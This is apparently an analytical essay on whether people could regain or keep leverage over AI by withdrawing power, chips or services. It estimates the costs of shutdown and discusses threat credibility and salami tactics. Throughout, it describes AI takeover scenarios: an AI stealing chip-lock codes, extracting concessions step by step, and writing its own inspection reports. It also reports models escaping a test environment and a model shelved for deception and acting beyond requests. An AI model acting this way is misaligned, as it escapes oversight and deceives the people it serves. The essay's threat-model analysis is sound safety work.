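Losing skills makes the human half of this harder. The mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) has a threshold of AI performance beyond which human ability drops abruptly, and people don't regain their skills as easily as they lost them if the AI disappears. In the model, a civilisation that has fully delegated a skill cannot recover it through policy alone. Skills are lost most easily when AI is perfectly reliable, because then nobody has to practise. The suggested remedy is regular "fire drills" in which people work without AI, much as the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots do more manual flying. The threshold is still a hypothesis because no long-term study has tested it.

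*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar threshold for institutions. A ministry that has lost its experts would need years of steady funding to replace them, but each crisis would create more urgent uses for the money, and AI would provide quicker answers. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity becomes too low to recover after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. The exact dates deserve little weight because they come from a simulation, not from observed institutions. Sahoo's proposal to give long-term work a constitutionally protected budget and reserve some major decisions for humans, even though this is inefficient, is more useful.

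With either remedy, people would still have to disable the robots that had replaced them, or stop AI from using those robots.

People could try to build the dependence into the machines. For example, chips could be designed to stop working unless a person enters a new code every month. An AI running on those chips would need somebody to enter the code, however clever it was, but it would also have a strong reason to steal the codes or make chips without the lock. The locks would have to resist a very capable attacker, and they would have to be in nearly all powerful chips before AI could make its own, because adding them later would require its consent.

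### Help from AI that cares about people

People with no leverage could still regain influence if an AI chose to give it back. This would require at least one powerful AI that cared about them and could overcome or persuade the others.

An AI that no longer depended on people would have a reason to hand power back only if it valued their having a say. If it cared only about keeping them healthy and entertained, it might see letting them govern themselves as a needless risk.

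People would also have to recognise it, because an AI that wanted more power for itself could make the same promises. If people could still switch both AIs off, they could test them and correct a mistake. After losing that ability, people might have to trust whichever AI won.

AIs that care about people might also be able to help only for a limited time. Suppose they control 60% of all computing power, but their computing power grows by 8% a year while that of other AIs grows by 10%, because they spend some of their resources on people. They would lose their majority after about 22 years. They would have to act before then, or find a way to stop the others from growing faster.

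This is the only one of the four routes that could still work after people had lost all their leverage. It depends almost entirely on how well people designed AI beforehand.

### Negotiating a return

People might also bargain for their influence back, as groups with little formal power have done before. Britain's Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832 after riots and fears of revolution, although most of its members owed their seats to the old system. They gave up some power because refusing looked more dangerous.

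People would need something to offer or threaten when negotiating with AI. Several rival AIs might each want human support, for example because people still owned useful land or because the rivals would accept a human judge. A single AI that needed nothing from people would have no such reason to make concessions.

People would also need a way to make the AI keep its word after they had disarmed. Exchanging things in small steps would be safer, with the AI handing over one region's power grid before people gave up anything else. If the AI stopped halfway, people would at least keep what they had received, provided the AI could not easily take it back.

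A deal would therefore be easiest to make while people still had leverage. It could include rights to inspect AI systems, veto certain decisions and reverse a transfer of power. People would have to keep enough independent strength to enforce those rights later.

### What the United States kept

After the Soviet atomic test, the United States could rebuild its lead without relying on anyone's goodwill, because it still had the factories, uranium supplies and laboratories it needed.

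People who had lost their leverage would have to rebuild it in an economy that AI already ran. They might need AI's permission to use the factories, its help to understand how the factories work, and its networks to organise. An AI acting to keep its position could deny them all of these.

The United States never regained its monopoly on nuclear weapons, so in that sense the loss was irreversible. This did not ruin the country, because its survival had never depended on the monopoly. A permanent loss of leverage over AI would likewise be much less serious if people had another reliable source of safety.

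### What is argued and what is assumed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have less reason to restore human influence once they stop needing people. This is an important part of the case that lost leverage can't be recovered, but their paper has less evidence that nothing could make institutions need people again. For example, a solar storm might destroy the robots, or rival AIs might start competing for human allies.

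Kokotajlo's examples mostly assume that the loss is permanent. If a story begins with rivals whom nobody can persuade in time, it already assumes that persuasion will fail. The examples show that the point of no return could come before a visible takeover, but not how likely that is.

Mohseni's bargaining model does not include the possibility of people making AI more dependent on them again. In the skill and institutional models, recovery fails beyond a certain threshold. That threshold is derived from equations for how quickly people lose and regain abilities, and nobody has measured those rates for whole societies.

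A more direct argument for permanence is based on how dictatorships end. Dictators grow old, and their guards and officials can desert them, so even a very secure regime gives its opponents new chances every few decades. A self-sufficient AI would not age or need human guards, so the chance of recovery could keep shrinking. But for the loss to be permanent, the AI would also have to keep the same goals through every repair, copy and upgrade, perhaps for thousands of years, and nobody knows whether an AI could do that.

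## What would withdrawing support from AI cost people?

If people might never get their leverage back, they have a strong reason to use it while they can. They would do so by withdrawing some or all of the power, chips, maintenance or access they supply to AI.

The withdrawal cost is what people themselves would lose by withdrawing support from AI. They would lose the services AI provides and much of the money invested in chips, data centres and AI companies. They would also face disruption wherever nobody can do a job without AI any more. Economists have estimated the value of some of these services and can roughly estimate the lost investment. The disruption is much harder to measure, because no country has ever given up AI after coming to rely on it.

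### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Many people use chatbots for free, so sales figures miss most of what they would lose. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead offered people money to stop. They surveyed about 1,500 American AI users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, with samples that matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person answered a single question about whether they would go without every AI tool for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a certain sum.

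The sum was one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, which the economists assigned at random. People find it hard to name a price for something they get free, but they can usually say yes or no to an offer. From the answers, the economists estimated the probability that a user would accept an offer of p dollars:

Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the answers. The median user is the one for whom this probability is one half. To get the average, the economists added up the share of users who would refuse at each price from zero to $500. They then multiplied the average by the number of users and by 12 months.

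| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment wanted per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

AI's total consumer surplus is what it is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a regularly updated web page, estimates it at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July, so the increase since March came from new users.

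*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at 2.5% of American GDP, or about $840 billion a year, which implies a GDP of around $34 trillion. The consumer surplus is therefore worth about 0.5% of GDP, although most of it is not part of GDP because nobody pays for it.

### Why the average is so much higher than the median

In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The average amount users required was more than ten times as high because a minority valued AI very highly.

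Suppose six users out of ten would give up AI for $5, three would want $100 and one would want $5,000. The median is $5 and the average is $533. But the survey's highest offer is $500, so its method would value the last user's access at $500 and give an average of $83.

In the March survey, 12% of people refused even $500. If they would have wanted $2,000 on average, the average for all users would rise to about $305, and the yearly total to about $420 billion. The estimate is therefore most uncertain for the people who would lose the most.

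### What the survey leaves out

The survey covers what individuals get from AI tools they knowingly use. It leaves out the profits of AI companies and most of what other businesses gain, and its total doesn't count anyone over 64. People may also forget the AI inside search engines and customer service lines.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, since someone can put off a coding task until next month but not indefinitely. On the other hand, the survey question was hypothetical, and people who take online surveys may like technology more than most. The estimate also ignores harms such as compulsive use, which withdrawing AI would reduce.

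Another problem with using the survey to predict the effects of a general withdrawal is that each person imagined losing AI while everybody else kept it. The survey could overstate the loss to a student who wants $200 to give up AI because her classmates would get ahead of her, but who might not mind if they all lost it together. It could also understate the loss to a patient who never uses a chatbot and would accept $1, without realising that his hospital uses AI to schedule operations.

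Revenue gives a very rough idea of the business side. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI services in the United States earned perhaps $100 billion from end users in 2025. Customers presumably thought the services were worth at least that much. Adding this to the consumer surplus gives about $280 billion a year, a little under 1% of GDP. The sum combines figures from different years and leaves out any benefit to businesses beyond the price they pay, so the true figure could easily be higher.

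A loss of that size would be painful but not ruinous. It also fits the findings of Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that most firms so far use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on U.S. productivity still looks small.

### How much of America's growth comes from AI?

The figures behind the common claim that AI is holding up the American economy mostly measure spending on building and equipping data centres, and economists disagree about how to count even that. These figures don't establish what the claim implies, that switching AI off would cause a deep recession.

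According to Gizmodo, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year.

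The estimates differ so much largely because of imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. Furman got 92% by counting the investment without subtracting the imports.

Morningstar thinks zero is too low because it leaves out the buildings, equipment other than computers, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Including these, it estimates that AI added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, or 0.6 if official statistics measured computing equipment properly. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) also estimates 0.4 points for 2025 and expects about the same for 2026. This seems more plausible than zero, since American workers construct the buildings.

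The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the government's upward revision partly to AI construction and software. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

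Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that the imports subtracted about 1.5 points from US GDP growth, partly because companies were buying ahead of a 15% tariff starting on 4 December. Statisticians subtract imports only to remove foreign production they have already counted under investment, so the subtraction doesn't mean that the chips made Americans poorer.

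Furman has since estimated the wider effects with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of this went on imports. He concludes that construction and equipment alone have raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings this to 0.6%.

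### Why investment is a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown

None of these estimates measures what AI does once it is built. A new bridge adds to investment while workers build it but adds almost nothing after it opens. If the city closed it ten years later, though, people who had bought homes on the far side would have no way to get to work.

An imported chip adds nothing to GDP on the day a company buys it, but people would lose everything it does if they switched it off. Much of the work that AI does for businesses is also invisible in GDP, which counts only final products. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) explains that most AI output is used to make other products. If a bank uses AI to answer its customers, for example, the statistics show only the banking.

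Investment figures can also overstate the loss, because the people who build data centres could build other things. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that housing investment shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres displaced home building. If data centre construction stopped, some of the electricians working on it would go back to wiring houses.

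### What investors and lenders would lose

Withdrawing support from AI would make a lot of expensive equipment useless and cause share prices to fall. Furman thinks share prices matter more to the economy than the data centres do. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

In his simulation, if the data centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He presents this as one model's output and doesn't treat it as definitive. In the simulated bust, everyone also keeps using the AI they already have, whereas a complete withdrawal would take away those services too.

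Share prices depend on what investors expect, so they would fall as soon as investors thought a withdrawal was likely, possibly months before anybody switched anything off. If the government then changed its mind, shareholders might recover most of their money, but a company that had gone bankrupt in the meantime would not reopen.

Until recently, shareholders would have borne most of these losses, because the big AI companies paid for their data centres out of their own earnings. The New York Fed (2026) reports that this changed in late 2025, when the companies began investing more cash than their businesses brought in and borrowed more than $100 billion. They also have hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. Lenders and landlords would therefore lose money too, and lenders with heavy losses tend to lend less to everyone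 else.

Adding the fall in AI companies' share prices to the value of the lost services would count some of the loss twice, because those prices depend on expected sales of the same services.

### What outages show

On 3 September 2026, three of the most popular AI services had problems at the same time. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors began to rise on Claude at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's outage started at 13:30, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed shortly before 15:00. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, though Google did not confirm it. Nobody has shown that the failures had a common cause.

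A programmer who can't reach Claude can normally switch to ChatGPT. For part of that day, they may not have been able to, so the outages were a little more like a withdrawal than if only one service had failed.

Smaller disruptions have become common. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analyzed 3.72 million problem reports about AI and cloud services that Americans filed on its website Downdetector. It counted a disruption day each time a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, out of a possible 360 (four services over 90 days).

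Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days and ChatGPT for only two, so this doesn't mean that AI in general became eight times less reliable. Claude also had hardly any reports in early 2025, which lowered its median, so some of its later disruption days may only reflect more people using it. The count also covers complaints rather than lost work. A thousand people who each lose five minutes could file more reports than one company that loses a whole day.

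A long withdrawal of AI may harm people more than outages suggest, because people can wait for an outage to end. A lawyer who loses AI for three hours can answer her emails and draft the contract in the afternoon, but if she loses it for a year, she has to draft every contract herself or hire help. However, outages come without warning, whereas people who knew a withdrawal was coming could train staff and find their old software.

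A slightly longer test came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Later research on the ban found much smaller effects on programmers, so this estimate may be too high.

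The recovery is less encouraging than it sounds, because many Italians got around the ban with tools that hid their location. Those tools would not help if the data centres were off. Researchers who tracked the share prices of Italian firms concluded that the ban had still hurt businesses and changed how investors behaved, as WashU (2023) reported.

Three years later, many more people use AI and they use it for more things, so the same ban would probably do more damage.

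### Why the cost rises with reliance

Imagine a hospital where AI checks 1,000 prescriptions a day. The hospital still employs ten pharmacists who could each check 60 a day by hand, so if the AI stopped, they could check 600 and the other 400 would have to wait. A few years later, only two pharmacists are left. The AI does the same work as before, but if it stopped now, 880 prescriptions would have to wait.

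Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect something like this to happen across the economy. Companies that let AI make decisions pull ahead of those that refuse, so the others are forced to adopt it too. AI then makes business faster and more complicated, so people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take over. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it with the power grid, which people could in principle switch off, but only with immense losses.

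Electricity is a good comparison for AI. A factory owner in 1900 who lost electricity could often go back to steam because she still had the steam engine. Her great-grandchildren, with no steam engine left, would have had to close the factory.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how entanglement could happen but don't measure how far it has gone. Current evidence suggests it is still at an early stage. In the March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user had help from AI with about 10% of their work, while 12% had help with more than half. The median payment users wanted for giving up AI had more than tripled in eight months, but from a very low base.

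Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients. A few months after they started, they found one in only 22% of the patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have changed as well.

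Other evidence points the opposite way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novices 34% more. The benefits continued during outages, so the agents seemed to have learned from the assistant, according to a summary of the research (*Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work*, 2026).

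How each group used AI may explain this. The support agents could read each suggestion and decide whether to use it, so they saw examples of good replies all day. The doctors' system pointed out growths for them, which may have made them search less carefully. If so, the harm from withdrawing AI will depend on how people use it as well as how much. It will grow fastest in jobs where AI does the work alone, because nobody works alongside it and learns from it.

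### The bomb and the American economy

The United States could have given up its atomic monopoly without disrupting daily life. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, at 0.4% of US GDP. Spending on data centres is now about six times that share. More importantly, the bomb had no domestic use. If Truman had handed every bomb to the United Nations in 1946, the workers who made them might have lost their jobs and the country would have lost some military protection, but hospitals, banks and farms would have carried on as before.

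Threatening to use nuclear weapons did not require Americans to give anything up unless the threat failed and led to war. People would have to give things up as soon as they withdrew support from AI, even if the AI never retaliated.

People also become more dependent on AI as they use it, whereas the American economy did not become more dependent on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. People would therefore probably lose more by withdrawing in five years than by withdrawing now.

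### From partial to total withdrawal

People don't have to choose between keeping AI and switching it all off. They could stop training new models, restrict what existing ones do, or shut everything down, with very different costs:

| Step | What people lose at first | What they lose later | Effect on existing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training new models | Little except share values | Better and cheaper AI | It keeps running |
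| Limit some uses | AI's help with certain jobs | Savings from automating those jobs | It keeps running with less access |
| Shut everything down | All AI services, and whatever depends on them | Much of the investment in AI | It stops unless somebody restarts it |

Training uses a lot of computing power that does nothing for today's users. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the United States spent $219 billion on AI computing in 2025. They assume companies split this about equally between serving users and developing new models, though they have little data on the split. On that assumption, halting training and research would have freed about $110 billion worth of computing that year. Companies could have used some of it to serve their customers, who might have noticed faster replies.

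The harm would come later, as people missed out on improvements. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI at a given level of quality falls by about 94% a year, so a task that costs $100 today would cost about $6 in a year. If research stopped, better chips would still reduce the price, but more slowly. A medicine that a better model would have helped to find might also arrive years late, and some patients would die waiting for it. It would be very hard to identify them, so this harm would attract less attention than an outage.

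Limiting particular uses of AI can be cheap if people do it early. A government could require every power grid that uses AI to employ enough operators to run it by hand, and to have them practise. Customers would pay the wages of operators who usually had little to do, but the country could switch off the AI without a blackout. The hospital that kept all ten pharmacists would pay eight more salaries every year, and 480 more patients a day would get their medicines in a shutdown. Imposing the limit after the pharmacists had gone would take much longer, because the hospital would first have to train new ones.

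A total shutdown would be the most expensive option, and the $280 billion estimate doesn't include the disruption it could cause, which would depend largely on how people carried it out. Blocking AI programs while leaving other software alone would do the least damage, but it would need the cooperation of everyone who runs a data centre. Cutting the power to whole buildings would be simpler, but it would also shut down any email, payment and medical records systems running in them. The last resorts that Vermeer considered, such as shutting down the internet, would do much more harm than losing AI would.

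People could also shut AI down gradually. If they took two years, hospitals would have time to hire pharmacists and companies to find their old procedures or write new ones, but an AI that wanted to keep running would also have that time to prepare.

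## Would humans carry out a threat to withdraw?

People have little reason to fear a threat if carrying it out would be worse for the threatener than giving way. For example, a hotel that threatens to close for the summer unless its laundry company cuts prices will probably not get a discount, because the laundry company knows that closing would cost the hotel far more than the discount would save.

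Anyone who threatened to stop supplying AI with power or chips could have the same problem, because they would lose the AI's services too.

### What makes a threat believable

People believe some threats without having to be convinced. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling writes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted that they would defend France. Americans would obviously rather fight than lose California, but it was less obvious that they would rather fight the Soviet Union than lose France, so the United States had to work to convince people that they would.

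One way to make a threat believable is to make giving way impossible. If an army burns the bridge behind it, an enemy who expected it to retreat has to think again. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls realizing as a graduate student that people can sometimes gain power over an opponent by limiting their own choices. A promise does little if it is easy to break. A government's promise is more believable if breaking it would make everyone doubt its other promises.

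Schelling also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, his term for making somebody do something. A driver who parks across a road has done all she needs to do, and the next driver has to decide whether to crash into her. If he wants to make her move, he has to speed towards her and convince her that he can't stop.

Withdrawal would often be compellence. To get back a port that an AI had taken over, for example, people would have to cut off the AI's supplies until it gave up the port. As Schelling points out, people who apply this kind of pressure have to be able to bear it for as long as it takes to work. If the AI had enough spare parts for 18 months and withdrawal reduced people's output by 20%, they would lose 30% of a year's output before the AI ran short.

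A threat to withdraw works much better when the side making it would lose little by carrying it out. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Truman could easily have carried it out, because the Americans did not need to keep the French army supplied.

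### What a threat to withdraw can back

It is simplest to begin by treating all humans as one decision-maker. Suppose that giving way to an AI on some issue would cost them d, withdrawing would cost them w, and withdrawing has a probability q of getting them what they want. They do better by withdrawing if

q × d > w

If withdrawal is certain to work and costs 1% of a year's output, it can back any demand worth more than 1%. If it costs 20%, it can back only the gravest demands. Here are some invented disputes:

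| What people would lose by giving way | Value, as a share of a year's output | Withdraw if it costs 1%? | Withdraw if it costs 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of one company's AI | 0.5% | no | no |
| Human approval of changes to the power grid | 3% | yes | no |
| Human control of the courts | 15% | yes | no |
| All influence over their future | far more than 100% | yes | yes |

If withdrawal had only a 50% chance of working, the thresholds would double to 2% and 40%.

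The 1% case is close to the rough estimate of what Americans would lose today if AI services disappeared, not counting disruption. A 20% loss would be closer to the Great Depression, when American output fell by about a quarter.

As people rely more on AI, then, they lose their leverage in small disputes first. This could happen long before AI can run without them, because Mohseni's θ measures how much an AI could do without people, while how much people would lose by withdrawing depends on what they can do without AI. Even if θ were still 0, meaning that AI would stop completely without human help, an AI could safely ignore a demand worth 3% if it knew that people would lose 20% by enforcing it.

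People would give way too often if they judged each dispute only by its immediate cost. Losing the right to inspect a company's AI might cost them 0.5% this year. But if the AI then hid problems that cost them 3% a year for the next decade, they would have done better to withdraw, even if withdrawing cost them 20%.

### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman studied a similar problem in trade. His 1945 book showed how a dominant country could arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself (Eichengreen 2026). One of his cases was Germany in the 1930s, which sought this kind of power over smaller and weaker countries (American Affairs).

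Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, which buys only 2% of its imports from the small country. If trade stopped, many farmers in the small country would be ruined, while shoppers in the large one would pay a little more for tomatoes. Either government could stop the trade, but only the large country's threat to do so would be believable.

People are in the large country's position as long as AI needs their power stations and they can manage without AI. As they come to rely on AI more, they could end up in the small country's position.

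Economic sanctions are a better-studied kind of withdrawal. A country that stops trading with another usually loses something too. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid and sanctions, reports that targets are more likely to give way if the threat is credible and the sanctions would hurt them a lot. A government also loses less when a threat succeeds than when it imposes the sanctions.

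Researchers who studied threats and imposed sanctions separately found that severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions are both associated with success at every stage. Other findings are less consistent. Some studies find that sanctions work better against allies, and others find that they work worse.

Governments seldom threaten sanctions that would badly damage their own economies, so it is hard to learn from this record how much damage they would accept. In 1980 President Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The embargo cost the United States far less than 1% of its output, but it angered American farmers, and the Soviet Union bought grain elsewhere. President Reagan lifted it in 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

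That case suggests that a threat can fail if the people who bear the cost have enough votes, even when the country as a whole could easily afford to carry it out.

### Losing leverage in small steps

An opponent who knows how large a demand would make people withdraw can keep each demand smaller than that. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name of this approach to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had defeated his rivals by cutting them off like slices of salami.

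Schelling illustrates salami tactics, which means defying a threat in steps too small to trigger it, with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade, goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, imagines how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin this way. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union sends a division to keep things calm, then cuts the road to West Berlin and calls this an exercise of its sovereignty. As the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them. The Soviet Union ends up with the city, though no single step looks like an invasion.

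Suppose an AI wants 30 concessions from people, who would lose 2% of a year's output with each concession and 5% by withdrawing. If they consider each concession separately, they will never withdraw, and will eventually lose 60%. If they realise at the start that all 30 demands are coming, they will do better by withdrawing immediately, provided this would stop the demands.

Humans could still withdraw later. If they would lose 5% by withdrawing, it would be worth doing as long as at least three concessions were left to protect, since these would be worth 6%. But if growing reliance on AI had raised the loss to 20%, they would have to withdraw while at least 11 were left. Waiting therefore leaves them with less to protect and makes them lose more by protecting it.

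The demands might look reasonable. An AI running a data centre could ask to postpone a safety inspection by a day for urgent repairs. The next delay might last a week, and after a year the inspectors might be reading reports the AI had written about itself.

Maass finds that small steps are most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the other side is unlikely to reverse the steps, they are easy to carry out before anyone can respond, and the side taking them can calm fears about what comes next. All four conditions could hold for an AI that people relied on heavily.

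Small steps can backfire. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union took such steps in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a country that can't define exactly what it will tolerate may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. People could likewise occasionally withdraw over a minor violation, even at a loss, so that an AI could never be sure which demands were safe. This would be much easier to keep up if withdrawing meant a loss of 1% rather than 20%.

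### When survival is at stake

People can believably threaten to do something that would badly hurt themselves if the alternative is worse. Schelling notes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up all night checking whether it was worth it. People who believed that an AI was about to kill them or permanently take away their influence might accept losing 20% of their output, or far more.

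So people could lose their leverage in ordinary disputes but keep it in the dispute that matters most. This is a good reply to the claim that dependence makes every threat empty. But the leverage helps only if people recognise what is at stake while withdrawal can still work, and if the AI expects them to.

Humans may find it difficult to carry out a threat to withdraw if they lose their influence gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing a job to AI need not be permanent while people can still replace the AI and have institutions able to reverse the decision. The best time to object is before people lose that ability and those institutions, when nothing dramatic has happened.

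Evidence of danger can also arrive too slowly, as Anthropic (2026) describes for biological weapons. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

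Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, expects this period of uncertainty to last a long time (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that AI would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

If he is right, people may have to decide whether to withdraw while they still disagree about whether their survival is at stake. Those who doubt that it is will weigh the certain loss from withdrawing against a danger they don't believe in.

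### How companies and lawmakers behaved in 2026

Humanity has never had to make this choice, but AI companies have faced smaller versions of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It stopped some research work and restarted it piece by piece as it made each part more secure. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

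In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was too deceptive and willing to do more than people had asked without checking with them.

These decisions show that a leading company will accept some losses for safety, even while competing hard. But customers lost very little. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before. Customers kept the models they already relied on and waited perhaps a month or two for an improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

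The company may also have benefited from its August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom argues that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Axios points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic had earlier backed away from a much larger sacrifice. From 2023, its policy implied that it would pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. It said it had introduced its current safeguards "at reasonable costs", but that one company might be unable to meet the stricter standards planned for more capable models. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet them in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect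 would be similar.

This fits the 1% and 20% example well, since Anthropic kept the cheap safeguards and abandoned the expensive promise. Competition was also a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a similar remark by an executive. In terms of the inequality above, Anthropic thought w was high and q was low. The new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, or if every competitor with comparable models has strong safety measures and Anthropic has to catch up.

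Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, doubt that Anthropic would have carried out the pause in its old policy, which had an escape clause in case competitors were less careful. They still worry about losing the commitment, because a real pause would have been a believable sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and because other companies may now weaken their own promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Schelling expected this loss of trust when a commitment is abandoned, and it makes the next threat harder to believe.

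US lawmakers proposed going further in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. An article in *Reason* magazine that November argued that the bill would also criminalise today's AI. It has not become law, so nobody has had to live with its consequences. A ban on systems that don't exist yet would also be easier to accept than switching off ones that hospitals and banks already use.

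None of these cases tests whether people would give up a fifth of their output, or whether doing so would change an AI's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding how to develop their own products, and no AI was bargaining with them.

Anthropic's reasons also show why treating humans as one decision-maker makes their position look stronger than it is. Suppose ten countries could each protect something worth 5% of their output by withdrawing together, at a cost of 2% each. A single decision-maker acting for all ten would withdraw. But if any nine countries are enough, each would rather let the other nine pay. If two countries try this, the withdrawal fails. An AI that understood this could ignore a threat that humanity as a whole would have good reason to carry out.

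### Making withdrawal cheaper

People could make their threats more believable by reducing what it costs to carry them out.

People could make a threat to withdraw more believable by preparing many small steps instead of one total shutdown. Schelling thought that a rich and responsible government should plan a series of responses and not depend on seeming reckless. He notes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because it is easier to turn off the water and electricity and wait. If cutting an AI off from a single port cost people 0.1% of their output, they could do it over a dispute worth 0.2% of output, when nobody would believe a threat to shut down everything. But the AI might accept such a small penalty, and slow pressure would give it time to find other suppliers.

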